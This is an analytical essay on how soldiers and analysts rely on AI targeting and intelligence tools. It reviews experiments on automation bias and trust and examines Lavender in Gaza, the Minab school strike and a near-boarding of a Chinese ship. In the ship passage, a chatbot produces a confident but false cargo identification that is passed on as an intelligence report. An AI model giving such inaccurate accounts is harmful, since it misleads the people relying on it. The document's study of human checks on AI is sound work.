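The main results come from the easier rounds in which an AI gave advice. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). Both totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, which would make the error look rarer than it was. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. On either measure, cadets made the error less than half as often as civilians.

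The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft in the practice pictures correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, so they had more reason to stand by their own answers. The difference between the groups is still clear after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. But five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill, so skill could still explain some of the remaining difference.

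The cadets were also cautious about human advice. They changed their answer in 6.5 per cent of rounds with an AI and 6.1 per cent of rounds with a human analyst, which suggests that they trusted their own answers, whoever disagreed. These figures come from the paper's text, since the tables don't compare kinds of adviser. The text gives overall switching rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians, but the tables show 14 and 23 per cent of all rounds with advice. The text doesn't explain the discrepancy. The tables are probably the better guide to how often people switched, because their figures match the measure in the original survey.

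Again on the measure in the text, cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had finished its testing and training, and in 4.6 per cent when told it hadn't. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a fully trained adviser more is the right habit, but it didn't help in this experiment because both advisers were wrong equally often.

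The paper also reports algorithm aversion, at similar rates in both groups. Cadets failed to follow correct advice in 229 rounds (44.4 per cent) and civilians in 718 (45.1 per cent). Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them any more willing to take good advice. They acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

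The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. If the totals do cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly would therefore count as rejecting the advice when the AI confirmed the answer. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds would have come with correct advice. If cadets were as accurate as in practice, they had already answered about 199 of these correctly. In the other 59 or so, they would have kept their wrong answer about 30 times. By the same estimate, civilians would have kept theirs in about 300 of 380 such rounds. These figures are rough, because participants were probably less accurate against the clock than in practice. But they suggest that the 45 per cent mostly reflects agreement with the AI, and that the two groups may have differed despite their equal rates.

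The experiment also does not show why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and AI education explain the difference, but West Point also selects its students. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and they did so three years after the civilians, when many more people had used a chatbot. Seventy-two per cent of the cadets were male, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians, who came from nine countries. Testing cadets when they arrive at the academy and again before they leave would separate the effect of training from that of selection.

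### Labels that nobody seemed to use

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave another group of trainee officers a more realistic task. The 81 students of the Australian Defence Force Academy operated a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached or walked past a friendly soldier. Participants could fire by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

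Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software draws on a video feed, which were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and other clips had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants decided correctly. Participants seem to have relied on what they could see for themselves. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists about military AI, who expect fewer mistakes, and pessimists, who expect blind trust, both assume that soldiers will take notice of it.

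In the clips where the stranger came out of a cabin, participants made many more mistakes when he held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the researchers used a standard logistic model, their estimates for the clearer footage imply that participants decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time with the rifle and about 29 per cent with the camera, which would mean that most shot the man with the camera. Accurate labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but there is no sign that they did.

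With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Its estimates are compatible with correct labels raising the figure for the camera from 29 to about 38 per cent. The researchers had also warned participants that labels could be wrong, which may have persuaded some to ignore them altogether. Ignoring reliable labels would be algorithm aversion, but many of these were false by design, so ignoring them was reasonable. The labels also named objects rather than advising whether to shoot, so a participant could have believed the word "camera" and still thought that the man was a threat.

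### Approving a strike on a machine's word

Participants in all these experiments looked at a picture or a film themselves, but officers who approve strikes often have only someone else's account of a target. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested the second situation with Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 participants and a detailed replica of a real targeting system. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* sets out the project's plan, in which participants would judge intelligence from either an AI or human analysts. They might defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer people because of the AI's limitations and doubts about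 who would be accountable.

Shereshevsky reports that in a study he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. He says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

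This is the most relevant of the experiments because the participants were military personnel and their decision was close to the one operators face when using targeting software. It is good evidence that officers don't automatically defer to a machine, but comparing two sources can't show whether people trust either of them too much. If officers approved 80 per cent of wrong recommendations from analysts and 70 per cent of those from software, they would seem averse to the software while still approving most of its mistakes.

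A preference for the human source isn't necessarily a mistake. An officer may know from experience how good her analysts are but not how good the software is. She can also reasonably expect an analyst to notice anything odd. If the software's recommendations were worse, approving fewer of them would be correct rather than a sign of algorithm aversion.

Some of the reluctance may have little to do with accuracy. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants advised by the robot often doubted its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another found it "useful for intel" but not for advice. These participants seem to have accepted that a machine can make predictions, but not that it should make judgements. No participant mentioned following the robot blindly, but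 this is weak evidence that none did, because people who defer to advice usually give their own reasons for the decision.

### Does an explanation help?

*Black Box Warfare* also tested explainable AI, meaning features that show people why a system produced an output. Shereshevsky says that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and machine sources, but the abstract reports only that explanations reduced the aversion. It also reports that they promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

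Detail could plausibly help an officer assess a recommendation. If a system recommends striking a house as a command post and gives no reasons, she can only trust it or not. If the screen also shows that the phones of two known commanders were in the house last night and that a drone filmed men carrying in radio equipment, she can ask how old the film is or whether anyone else uses those phones.

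But reasons can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. If the phones now belong to the commanders' brothers and the radios were for a wedding, the officer might have rejected the recommendation without reasons but approved it with them. Similarly, the heatmaps helped the radiologists when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. Drawing on a review of the research, Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

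A smaller gap between the two sources therefore shows that explanations make officers treat machines and people more alike. To test whether explanations also improve decisions, researchers would have to include recommendations they know to be wrong and compare how often officers approve them with and without an explanation.

### What senior officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to find out what would make them trust a military AI. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American armed forces draw their generals and admirals from this group. Lushenko used a conjoint survey, which randomly varies many features of an imaginary case to measure how much each one matters. Every officer read nine descriptions of an AI system in a large war and rated each from strong distrust to strong trust,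 which Lushenko converted to a scale of 0 to 1.

The number of civilian casualties affected officers' trust most. With the other features varying at random, average trust was 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian casualties, 0.70 for the most precise systems in the survey and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also preferred a system that shared control with a human (0.68) to one that acted on its own (0.59), and they trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. They cared about regulation, whether international or American, but not about whether China or France also had the technology.

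The officers seem neither to trust AI blindly nor to oppose it. They wanted a human involved, but they trusted a system with shared control more than one that a person operated entirely by hand. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it would be a large part of the future. Another wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

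These ratings measure attitudes, and an officer who rates a system at 0.6 may still approve everything it recommends, or nothing. The descriptions also included results, such as how many civilians had died and how much the system had contributed to the mission. An officer who reads that a system killed hundreds of civilians has good reason to distrust it, but an operator would have only the system's prediction when making a decision.

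### Why the results differ

One likely reason is how much participants could see for themselves. The experiments are in order here, from the least to the most:

| | What participants could see | Compared with | Influence of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Holbrook and colleagues** | A symbol, for under a second | Their own first answer | They reversed 58 to 67% of the answers it contradicted |
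| **Horowitz and Kahn** | An aircraft with hidden features | Their own first answer | They changed at most about 46% of the answers it contradicted |
| **Dobos and colleagues** | A film of the person | The same task without labels | No detectable effect |

Across the experiments, people relied more on the machine when they could see less. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the reason, but results within them support the pattern. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and those who got every practice picture right changed theirs less often than those who got none right. In the drone simulation, people who deferred to the robot had been less confident in their first answer than those who didn't.

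If the pattern holds, an operator's reliance will depend on the kind of prediction she receives. An analyst can check a yellow box around a truck by looking at the truck. If she instead receives a score based on a man's phone records and contacts, she can't see whether he is a fighter, and reading the records herself might take hours. In that case she is more like the students who had glimpsed a symbol.

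*Black Box Warfare* doesn't fit on this scale, because its participants had to approve a strike, which takes judgement as well as a prediction. The role of judgement may also explain why the gap between human and machine sources grew with collateral damage. Suppose an officer thinks a target is 95 per cent likely to be real when her analysts identify it and 90 per cent likely when the software does. If a strike would endanger nobody else, she may require only 80 per cent certainty and approve both. If it would endanger a family, she may require 93 per cent and approve only the analysts' target. She trusts the software equally in both cases, but appears averse to it only when the stakes are high.

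What researchers said about the machine probably influenced participants more than its accuracy did. The robot's opinions were random, and the advice about aircraft was also right only about half the time, although researchers told some participants that the AI had passed extensive tests. The Australian trainees were told that their labels could be wrong. Participants couldn't learn the machine's real accuracy, because they got feedback only during practice or not at all. These experiments therefore measure how much people trust an unfamiliar machine. An operator who has used the same software for a year has seen it succeed and fail, and may have become less watchful.

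In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. An analyst using targeting software often sees the flag first, which makes her more likely to accept a wrong one, so the results could understate how far a flag would sway her. The aircraft experiments didn't test whether people overlook what a machine fails to flag, because participants couldn't revise their answers in rounds without advice.

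No participant was in danger, exhausted or answerable to a commander who wanted more targets. These pressures could make people rely on the machine more or less. A tired analyst may accept flags to save effort, but Lushenko cites research by Macdonald and Schneider which found that soldiers prefer crewed aircraft to drones when troops are under fire. Participants also knew that researchers were recording their choices, which may have made them more careful than they would be on the 200th flag of a night shift.

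Kahn and colleagues note that an army's standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such a procedure would approve wrong targets even if she had no automation bias. An experiment that tests people one at a time, with no orders to obey, would not detect this effect of command pressure, but Kahn and colleagues suggest that experiments with whole teams could.

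## What happened when armies used these predictions in war?

Reporting suggests that the Israeli military's procedures in the early months of the war in Gaza led officers to approve a machine's errors, whether or not they trusted it. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported that the military had let officers bomb people whom software had flagged, with hardly any checking.

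Two more cases come from the American war with Iran in 2026. A missile hit a school in the town of Minab, and American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after an analyst using a chatbot misidentified its cargo. Most details of all three cases come from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### Lavender in Gaza

Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets told +972 about a system called Lavender, according to Progressive Hub, which republished the article. Lavender predicted whether a person was a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers trained it on data about known militants, and it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many of those militants' characteristics they shared. A high score made someone a potential target. Fortune (2024) reported that Lavender's list included as many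 as 37,000 people at one point.

The training data also included some civil defence workers, who mostly do rescue and firefighting, and this would have made Lavender more likely to flag other rescuers. +972's sources also said that the number of targets kept changing as the army adjusted its threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

The officers said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the flags were wrong, because intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people by hand and found that 90 per cent were militants. The method was sound, but outsiders don't know what evidence the checkers used. If the figure held for the whole list of potential targets, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants, so Lavender would have made thousands of errors even though it wrongly flagged only about one non-militant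 in 600, a false-alarm rate that would look excellent in a test.

Officers did little to find those people. According to Longreads (2024), which summarised the investigation, the army didn't require them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man, and said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". A woman on the list was probably a mistake, because the groups' fighters are men, but this check can't catch other mistakes the sources described, such as flagging a policeman, a militant's relative or someone using a militant's old phone. Even if half of the wrong flags had been women and officers had caught them all, the share of correct flags would have risen only from 90 to about 95 per cent.

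The army could have checked each name for longer. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 officers working ten hours a day would have needed 37 days. The army would have attacked more slowly, and some militants would have moved in the meantime. When commanders accepted the 10 per cent, they, rather than the software, therefore decided how much delay was worth accepting to prevent a wrong death.

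Under the threshold formula, attacking on a flag that is right 90 per cent of the time makes sense only if killing the wrong man is less than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. The officers told +972 that most people on the list were of low importance. If sparing one of them did little harm, the army was treating the death of a wrongly flagged man as a fairly small harm too.

The army also had to predict whether a flagged man would be at home when the bomb fell. The Conversation describes another system in +972's account, called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when he returned home, often to his family. +972's sources said that sometimes he wasn't there when the bomb fell. If a flag was right 90 per cent of the time and the man was still at home 80 per cent of the time, only 72 strikes in 100 would have hit a militant.

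Bombing people at home also means that better identification would have prevented only some of the civilian deaths. +972's sources said that in the early weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Suppose the army bombs 100 homes and kills 15 bystanders in each, and ten of the targets are not militants. The ten mistaken strikes kill 160 civilians, including the targets, while the 90 strikes on real militants kill 1,350.

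In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order issued on the day of Hamas's attack had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. It was a separate investigation, so it gives some support to what +972's sources said about the limits, but it doesn't confirm their figures of 10 per cent and 20 seconds.

The Israeli military disputes much of +972's account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the military confirmed its intelligence officers use AI but said that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. In its statement, the military described a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives to attack. It denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and said that analysts must examine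 each target independently.

Part of the dispute is about words. A database that ranks people by how closely they resemble militants makes a prediction, whatever the army calls it. The more important disagreement is about how officers checked its output. Both sides could be partly right, since an army can have a written rule that requires an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on one. Records of how long officers took would settle this, but the military hasn't published any. Fortune couldn't verify the sources' claims. The Guardian also reported them, but from the same six interviews, so its article isn't independent evidence.

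Israel also used a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, to identify buildings and other facilities to bomb. According to The Conversation, an earlier +972 investigation reported that the system generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Israel's former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said in a 2023 interview that the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that its new machine produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. No error rate for the Gospel seems to be public, so it is even harder to assess than Lavender.

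### How a school stayed on a target list

In Minab, the wrong prediction was that a building still had its old use, and people seem to have made it long before the war. The United States had classified the site as an Iranian naval facility, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. At some point the building became a primary school, and satellite images studied by Amnesty International show that a wall separated it from the Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016.

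In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry.

The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people to type in changes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Like Minab, Syria had old records in the mid-2010s, when some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

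The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the satellite imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the wall had been standing for at least three years. If the reports are right, the imagery's age can't be the whole explanation, because the wall was already visible and whoever used the imagery either missed it or didn't realise what it meant.

Several checks could have caught the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how such a strike normally works, based on interviews with former military officials. The compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that staff select in advance, probably from a list that US Central Command has built over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything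 odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Nobody has established whether they did.

Another procedure, target vetting, is optional and tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

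Repeated reviews may have made the entry look more reliable than it was. Suppose 10 per cent of the old entries on a list are out of date, and a reviewer who looks at a roof from above approves 99 per cent of buildings that are still military and 90 per cent of those that have been converted. An approval is only 1.1 times as likely for a military building as for a converted one. Five independent approvals would raise the probability that the building is still military from 90 per cent to just under 94, but a commander who knew only that the target had passed five reviews might feel close to certain. If all five reviewers used the same file and old pictures, the later approvals would add almost nothing.

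A search outside the military's own files would have been far more informative. Albergotti says public information showed a school at the site, and that even a scan of Iranian business listings found it, according to Reuters. A barracks is very unlikely to be listed as a primary school, so one such listing should have outweighed any number of approvals based on the roof.

### Was AI to blame for Minab?

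The official account has come out slowly, mostly through leaks. President Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March, Turse (2026) had reported in *Pentagon Report* that an American "targeting error" had led to the deaths of at least 175 people. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* described a New York Times report that the military's inquiry would probably attribute the strike to old targeting data. By then, critics had begun to suspect AI, partly because the campaign was moving so fast. The Decoder cites reports that Maven, which had Anthropic's language model Claude built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

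A week later Albergotti's sources said that people were responsible. According to them, the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and it had identified this fixed site long before. Analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and had either missed the public information or failed to add it to the database. The article calls this an error that AI would be unlikely to make, since software can take in far more information than people can. But software that read only MIDB would have repeated the error, although it might have found the school if it had searched the internet.

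The Pentagon was slow to say more. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence. A separate inquiry had begun in March, and its investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the results were still unpublished. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July.

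In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review of a strike on an Iranian school and described its findings, which had not yet been released. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the causes included flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and the headline mentions only AI, which is one of the four causes listed. Erfan also reports that the military had relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take analysts hours, and that cuts had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians.

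The March and September accounts are compatible. People could have created the wrong entry and left it uncorrected for years, and others could then have relied on software that drew on it, which would be a shared-source error. It is unclear from the public summaries what "overreliance" means here. Maven may have proposed the school as a target, or staff may have chosen it themselves and assumed that the software had checked it. Or the software might have had no direct part in this strike but made the campaign so fast that reviewers had too little time. CBS News could not verify whether Claude was used in the strike.

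Several news organisations separately reported that an American missile hit the school and that the target record was out of date, so the evidence for these points is the strongest. Estimates of the dead run from about 150 to 175, and Bloomberg's count includes at least 123 children. The account of the analyst's note depends on the Los Angeles Times's reporting. AI's role is the least certain part, because the evidence for it comes from officials' descriptions of a document that the public couldn't read. A UN mission has since found grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in Iran, but that legal finding doesn't establish how the mistake happened.

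Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, mainly blames people for the error. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career while the military spent two decades on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, the staff who might have caught the error were scarce long before the recent cuts, and few people were available to check the software when it was introduced.

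### The Chinese ship

The error in the third case dates from the spring of 2026, when an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), based on four people familiar with it.

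*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board.

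Officials stopped the operation after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. It isn't clear who asked for this review or why. Officials caught the error because they checked the evidence behind the report. If they had only reread the report, they would have seen the same confident claim in a familiar format.

The format may have contributed to the harm. An officer who sees a chatbot's answer in a chat window can tell where it came from and might ask to see the manifest. If the same mistaken answer appears in a standard report, she is likely to consider it as reliable as the work of the human analysts who normally write such reports, even though nobody has checked it as they would.

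Commanders also needed to consider how rare such a cargo is. If one ship in 10,000 in the region carries parts for nuclear weapons, and a report like this one is 1,000 times as likely for such a ship as for any other, the chance that the report is right is only about 9 per cent. But the analyst may have had a reason to pick out this ship. If earlier intelligence had already raised the chance to one in 100, the same report would bring it to about 91 per cent. The commanders' confidence should therefore have depended heavily on what they already knew about the ship, which CNN's sources don't seem to have described.

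News outlets disagree on what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a language model makes up. The chatbot could also have misread real information. Carbon fibre goes into both bicycles and the centrifuges that enrich uranium, so a model might mistake a harmless entry on a manifest for a suspicious one. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, so it's impossible to say which happened. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that CNN also couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

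One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", a prediction that is hard to assess. A boarding would probably have caused a serious diplomatic dispute, but the boarding party would also have seen the cargo and could have left. Preparing a boarding also takes time, which gave officials a chance to recheck the report. A missile crew acting on an equally wrong report might not have had time to recheck it or a chance to see the target up close.

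All the details of the ship case come from CNN's four sources. The trade press, the Global Times and The Straits Times, in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeat CNN's report, so their coverage doesn't make the story any more certain. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command made no immediate comment to the news agency AFP. As far as these articles show, the military has neither confirmed nor denied the account.

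### How the failures differ

| | The prediction | The check | The failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gaza, from 2023** | This man is a militant | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that he is male | Commanders accepted a known error rate |
| **Minab, 2026** | This building is still a military site | Several reviews over the years | The record was out of date |
| **Chinese ship, 2026** | This cargo is for nuclear weapons | Officials re-examined the intelligence | A chatbot invented or misread a fact |

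The Gaza row follows +972's sources, whose account the Israeli military disputes.

The information that would have exposed the error was in a different place in each case. The Israeli army reportedly knew that about one flag in ten was wrong but not which ones, so finding the errors would have meant investigating each flagged person. An American analyst had noted that the site in Minab had changed, and the military only had to get that note to the people choosing targets. On the ship, the intelligence that the analyst had given the chatbot contained the evidence against the report.

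Demanding more certainty would have helped mainly in Gaza. If commanders had insisted on 98 per cent certainty instead of 90, the army could have raised the score at which Lavender flagged someone or spent longer on each name. In Minab the same demand might have changed nothing, because everyone who checked the record would have found the same answer. A chatbot asked how sure it was about the ship's cargo might well have written "98 per cent" even if that figure had no connection to how likely it was to be right.

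Automation bias explains some of these failures better than others. The analyst who passed on the chatbot's answer seems a clear example, since the intelligence was available and the answer was wrong. The officers in Gaza are a less clear example, because if their commanders had told them to treat the list as approved, they may have confirmed wrong flags without trusting the software. There is too little public evidence about Minab to say whether anyone trusted a machine more than its accuracy warranted.

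### Would people have done better without the software?

We can't answer this from the three cases, because nobody has published how often people without these systems would have made the same mistakes. Armies made such mistakes before they had these systems. An American strike on the hospital in Kunduz killed at least 42 people in 2015 (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*), two years before Project Maven began. In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified the people it was targeting.

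The only public comparison between people and targeting software tested how well they identify objects in images. In the results, released in 2024, Maven did worse than human analysts, and Air Force Times reports that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. None of the three failures was an error in recognising objects in images. Lavender scored people on their data, the school was a real building at the listed coordinates, and the chatbot was dealing with a list of cargo.

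Even a fair comparison of error rates would leave out the number of predictions. +972's sources said that before the war the army had marked only senior militants for attack in their homes, and that officers investigated each one individually. Suppose officers working by hand had produced 1,000 names and got 10 per cent of them wrong, the same error rate reported for Lavender. They would have listed 100 people by mistake, compared with 3,700 for Lavender.

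The cases are also unrepresentative, since the public hears mostly about errors that were disastrous or were leaked. CNN's sources said that errors like the one about the ship had happened before, but they didn't say how many, or how many accurate reports analysts had written with AI. If a false report led to an attack on a remote warehouse, for example, nobody might ever discover the error.

The Pentagon could supply some of the missing figures for Minab. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, so it presumably knows how many buildings it removed from the list because their use had changed. Investigators could then check what each building was in a random sample of those it hit. If reviewers had removed 40 converted buildings, and investigators estimated from the sample that they had missed another ten, the review would have caught about 80 per cent. The military could then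 run the original list through software with access to public maps and school listings, and see how many of the 50 it flagged.

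## When does a human check make the decision more accurate?

A reviewer can correct a machine's error only if she doesn't make the same error herself, so a check can add a lot of accuracy or almost none, depending on whether she and the machine go wrong in different cases. Staff reviewed the building in Minab several times and its entry stayed wrong, but officials who went back to the intelligence on the Chinese ship found the mistake before anyone boarded.

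### One reviewer, two kinds of evidence

Suppose software flags 1,000 vehicles as rocket launchers, and 900 of the flags are right. A reviewer examines each flag and rejects those she thinks are wrong. She keeps 95 per cent of the correct flags, or 855, and so rejects 45 real launchers.

If she has independent evidence, such as drone footage that the software didn't use, she might reject 80 of the 100 wrong flags. Of the 875 flags she keeps, 855 are then correct, so the precision rises from 90 per cent to almost 98. But if she sees only the faulty data that caused the software's errors, she might reject just 20 of the wrong flags. She then keeps 935, and the precision is about 91 per cent.

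| | Right flags kept | Wrong flags kept | Precision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | 900 | 100 | 90% | 900 |
| **Review of the same data** | 855 | 80 | 91% | 875 |
| **Review with independent evidence** | 855 | 20 | 98% | 935 |

The last column also counts the wrong flags that she rejected. On this measure, reviewing the same data makes the results worse, because she corrects 20 of the software's errors and adds 45 of her own. An army might still want the review, since the two kinds of mistake aren't equally bad. The review prevents 20 wrong attacks but causes 45 launchers to be missed, so it is worthwhile if a wrong attack is more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed launcher. With independent evidence, the review prevents 80 wrong attacks for the same number of missed launchers, so it is worthwhile even if a wrong attack is only 0.6 times as bad.

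An army that tested its reviewers only on overall accuracy could easily miss this. The reviewer would score 87.5 per cent with the same data and 93.5 per cent with independent evidence, but with the same data she would let through four times as many wrong flags. Her approval would also be much weaker evidence that a flag is correct, because she would be only about 1.2 times as likely to approve a correct flag as a wrong one, compared with 4.75 times with independent evidence. A commander who hears only that a reviewer approved the target can't tell whether she had independent evidence.

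### Twenty seconds or twenty minutes

The reviewer could check all 1,000 flags in under six hours if she spent 20 seconds on each. At 20 minutes each, she would need 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Suppose that in 20 seconds she can only reread the file, while in 20 minutes she can find and watch separate footage. The longer check then prevents 60 more wrong attacks and takes about five and a half extra hours of her time for each one prevented.

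That seems worthwhile to avoid a wrong attack, but the army needs enough reviewers at the right moment. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Reviewing 1,000 flags in a day for 20 minutes each would take 28 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift, and a large headquarters could probably find that many. Keeping up with software that runs continuously is much harder. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that Maven can make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, six reviewers working at once could spend 20 seconds on each recommendation, but spending 20 minutes on each would require 334 reviewers.

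Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. If the number of potential targets rises sixtyfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, a 20-minute check becomes a 20-second one, although nobody decided to shorten it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported a similar worry from witnesses in Congress, who said in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

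An army can save time by checking some of the targets an AI flags more carefully than others. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose software that would choose which targets need closer checks. It could weigh the AI's confidence in each target, the commander's tolerance for risk and the likelihood of harming civilians or friendly troops. Confident detections could go without a second inspection, but an officer would still have to authorise every attack.

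Checking only the 300 flags that the software is least sure about, at 20 minutes each, takes 100 hours. If those 300 contain 70 of the 100 wrong flags, the check raises precision to about 95 per cent and loses about 12 launchers instead of 45. But this works only if the software tends to be less confident when it is wrong. An outdated record like the one for Minab might not lower its confidence. The target would then go unchecked, and the officer authorising the attack would need evidence from elsewhere to catch the error.

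### Do people and machines make different mistakes?

People and machines work very differently, but their mistakes are often related because some cases are hard for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors who use language models, points out that the lesions radiologists find difficult to diagnose on mammograms are also difficult for AI. A truck under a tarpaulin in a blurred photograph is probably also hard for both to identify.

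*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar overlap in forecasts. People's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated, strongly on one set of forecasting questions and more modestly on a group of social science studies. The researchers then tried to make the models err differently, for instance by telling them to correct for human mistakes or to argue against the human's reasoning. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks.

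Even where people could correct a machine's errors, it is hard to know when they should overrule it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and the human right on 8.9 per cent of items. Always choosing the right judgement when the two differed could have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone, but simply combining the two sets of judgements raised it by only 0.4 points.

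Seeing the machine's output can also increase the overlap between human and machine errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors resembled the model's more closely when they had assistance. A reviewer who would have rejected 80 wrong flags on her own might therefore reject far fewer after seeing the software's reasoning, even if she also has the independent footage.

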